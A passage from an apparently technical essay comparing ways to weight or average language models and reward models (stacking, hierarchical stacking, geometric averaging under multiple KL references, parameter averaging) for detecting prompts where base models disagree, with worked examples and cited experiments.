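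A simple remedy is to screen the base models before averaging them. The developer could remove those that do badly on a broad test of ability, keep one from each group of near-copies, and weight the remaining models equally. The test should cover the subjects users ask about, because screening on the preference data alone would have the same flaw as stacking.

### Two tests from 2026

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, compared Bayesian weights with stacking on statistical models written by a language model. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 small statistical programs from a description of a problem, and the researchers discarded duplicates and programs that didn't run. The remaining programs predicted how much US counties lose each year to hurricanes, inland flooding or wildfires. For each hazard, they used 20 counties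 to fit the programs and choose the weights, and 10 more to test them.

| Hazard | Largest Bayesian weight | Stacking weights | Bayesian score | Stacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The scores are log predictive densities, so higher is better. Bayesian model averaging put its weight on a single program each time, as expected from the theory, while stacking spread the weight over two or three programs and predicted about equally well. Stacking spread the weight even though its objective included a term that penalised departures from the Bayesian weights.

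The hurricane result also shows that the data may only weakly constrain the weights. The program with all of the Bayesian weight had almost none under stacking, yet the scores differed by only 0.016. With 20 observations and many candidates, very different weights can be almost equally good.

Two programs that share the weight may make nearly identical predictions, so spreading the weight doesn't necessarily show disagreement. Bhide and colleagues report how the weights were distributed but not how far the predictions differed. The wider spread also didn't prevent serious errors. A score of −370 on ten counties means both combinations gave some of the actual losses almost no probability. Bhide and colleagues caution that their experiments don't establish that the weights recover the true epistemic uncertainty, and that the result depends on how good and how varied the candidate programs are.

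In his doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested ways of weighting language models in a group. He trained groups of six small models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which uses similar words but covers very different topics. He tried equal weights and weights that changed with every token, based either on the entropy of each model's prediction or on its KL divergence from the group's average. He used models whose training had emphasised different tokens, since these seemed more likely to need unequal weights.

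Weighting the models by entropy or by disagreement did not beat weighting them equally. The average loss was 7.68 with equal weights, 7.69 with entropy weights and 7.67 with disagreement weights, with margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03. Yunis suspects that the weights don't reflect whether a model that differs from the rest is right or wrong. A developer who sees one base model disagree with two others also can't tell from the disagreement alone whether that model is right.

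The weights came from rules of thumb rather than held-out data, so this did not test stacking. Yunis suggests trying held-out data next. The models were also very weak on Wikipedia. A loss of 7.68 corresponds to an even choice among roughly 2,200 tokens, so the models may have had little knowledge for better weights to bring out.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Ordinary stacking uses the same weights for every prompt, although one base model may be better on recipes and another on legal questions. Yao and colleagues (2021) let the weights vary with the input. A developer could sort labelled prompts by topic and estimate separate weights for each, but a topic with few labels would get erratic weights. Their method, hierarchical stacking, therefore pulls each topic's weights towards an average shared by all topics.

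With two models, the method works with the log-odds of the first model's weight and treats the topics' values as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a topic's own data favour the value a, with a standard error of s, the estimate for that topic is approximately

(a/s² + μ/σ²) / (1/s² + 1/σ²)

If a topic has many labels, s is small and the estimate depends mostly on that topic's own data. With no labels, s is infinite and the estimate is μ.

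Yao and colleagues tried this on a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells, using five models to predict which would switch to a neighbour's well. With no shared average, almost all the weights came out near 0 or 1. Hierarchical stacking pulled the weights for the small group with at least a high-school education (7% of respondents) towards the average, and it predicted new households better than ordinary stacking did. In polling data from the 2016 US presidential election, it also pulled the weights for states with few polls towards the national average. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) applies the method to models of stars.

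Weights that vary with the prompt can remain valid when the mix of topics changes. If cooking makes up 90% of the labels but only 10% of what users ask, the weights for cooking still apply. But Yao and colleagues' argument requires the new inputs to lie within the range of the training data, so it doesn't cover a topic with no labels. For extrapolation, they suggest leaving out a whole category at a time when scoring the models. This makes sense for reward models, which could train on every topic except gardening and then predict the gardening labels. It changes nothing for untuned base models, because they haven't trained on the labels for any topic.

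Hierarchical stacking can't determine which model to trust on an unlabelled topic, but it can show that the choice is uncertain. Suppose the shared average corresponds to a weight of 0.75 on the first model, σ is 1, and the two models give "apologise first" probabilities of 90% and 10%. The table shows 95% ranges for a topic with no labels and for one whose own data also favour 0.75 with a standard error of 0.2 on the log-odds.

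| Topic | Range for the weight | Range for "apologise first" |
|---|---|---|
| Many labels | 0.67–0.82 | 64–75% |
| No labels | 0.30–0.96 | 34–86% |

The range in the last column is wide only if the models disagree and the data don't show which one to trust. It therefore reflects both base disagreement and distance from the labels, and unlike base disagreement alone, it narrows with more labels. Yao and colleagues didn't propose it as a warning about preference data, and it would still miss prompts on which all the base models agree. It also needs labels on several topics to estimate σ. If every label is about cooking, the width of the range depends on an assumption about σ.

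### Tuning towards several base models at once

Preference tuning can also combine base models during training, by penalising the tuned model's distance from each of them:

maximise over π: average reward − β · Σ_k α_k · KL(π ‖ π_k)

The weights α_k add up to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution. Each KL term contains log π_k, and a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. The separate penalties therefore reduce to a single penalty for moving away from the geometric average of the base models, plus a term that π can't change. The optimum is

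π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^α₁ · … · π_K(y | x)^α_K · exp(r(x, y)/β)

With two possible responses, this means averaging the base models' log-odds and then adding the reward margin divided by β. The earlier base models P and Q have average log-odds of −0.5. With a reward margin of 0.5β, tuning them separately gave the first response probabilities of 82% and 18%, but tuning one model towards both gives it 50%. A user of the combined model would get either piece of advice equally often, which would look like ordinary variety even though tuning either base model separately produces a clear preference.

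Geometric averaging can also turn disagreement into false certainty. Suppose one base model answers "apologise first" 98% of the time and "ask a relative to mediate" 2% of the time, while another answers "give it time" 98% of the time and "ask a relative to mediate" 2% of the time. An ordinary average gives these answers 49%, 2% and 49% respectively. A geometric average gives zero probability to any answer that either model gives zero, so "ask a relative to mediate" rises to 100%. If the two base models are the only references, tuning can't restore either of the other two answers, however high their reward.

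There is a useful by-product, though. To make the geometric average add up to 1, one has to divide it by its total,

F = Σ_y π₁(y | x)^α₁ · … · π_K(y | x)^α_K

This total is 1 if the base models are identical and lower if they differ. In the example with the relative it is only 0.02, which shows disagreement that can't be seen in the combined answer. A developer who tunes this way could record −log F for each prompt as a warning. This measure is more sensitive than the Jensen–Shannon divergence to responses that one model almost never gives, and for long texts those differences would often be a matter of style.

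Reversing each KL penalty, to KL(π_k ‖ π), gives the ordinary weighted average of the base models instead. That average keeps every response that any of them supports, so it preserves more of their disagreement in the tuned model's answers. An earlier method from 2024 optimised an approximation and produced a harmonic average, which also gives almost no probability to a response that one base model nearly rules out. The theory assumes a single reward function for all the base models, so it doesn't cover differences in how they would extrapolate the labels.

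### Averaging the parameters

WARM, short for weight-averaged reward models, averages the parameters of several reward models that started from the same pretrained model. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, but it produces a single score, so there are no separate members' scores to compare.

In the earlier linear example, reward model A ended with weights of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for flattery, and B with 2 and −1. Averaging their parameters gives 2 and 0. The averaged model scores flattering and plain responses equally, as it would if A and B had both given flattery a weight of 0, so their disagreement can't be recovered from the average. A developer who wants both the warning and a model that takes less compute to run would have to score the prompts with A and B first and keep the results.

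Parameter averaging is also unsuitable for most sets of base models. Different families have parameter sets of different shapes, so their parameters often can't be matched up. Even when the shapes match, Yunis found that two networks could be averaged without losing performance only if they had shared the early part of training. Networks with separate starts lost performance when averaged, even if they later saw the same data in the same order. The models that can be averaged therefore have a common origin, so they are likely to share blind spots.

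### Matching the method to the purpose

Nobody appears to have compared these methods on preference-tuned language models, so most of the recommendations below are inferences from the mathematics and from experiments on other kinds of model.

| Purpose | Method | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Predict more data like the labelled data | Stacking, if there is enough held-out data | Proofs and statistical experiments |
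| Find prompts on which base models differ | Equal weights, after removing weak models and near-copies | Inference from worked examples |
| Find topics where the labels don't show which model to trust | The range of weights in hierarchical stacking | Inference; needs labels on several topics |
| Tune one model towards several base models | Geometric average, with −log F recorded for each prompt | Proof for the average, inference for the warning |
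| Run one cheap reward model | Parameter averaging, after measuring disagreement | Inference |

Bayesian model averaging suits none of these purposes, because it tends to converge on one model, which leaves no disagreement. Equal weights are the safer default for the warning itself. They will cause more false alarms than stacking, but a false alarm takes only a few extra labels to check, whereas stacking can hide a gap completely by giving a model a weight of 0.02.

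Researchers who tune several base models on the same preferences could compare averaging with stacking for fairly little extra work. All of the mixtures use the same predictions, so they could calculate the disagreement under each set of weights and check which one best identifies the prompts where the tuned models diverge. Labels on some of the topics those prompts cover, kept out of both the tuning and the choice of weights, would show whether stacking had discarded a model that turned out to be right.
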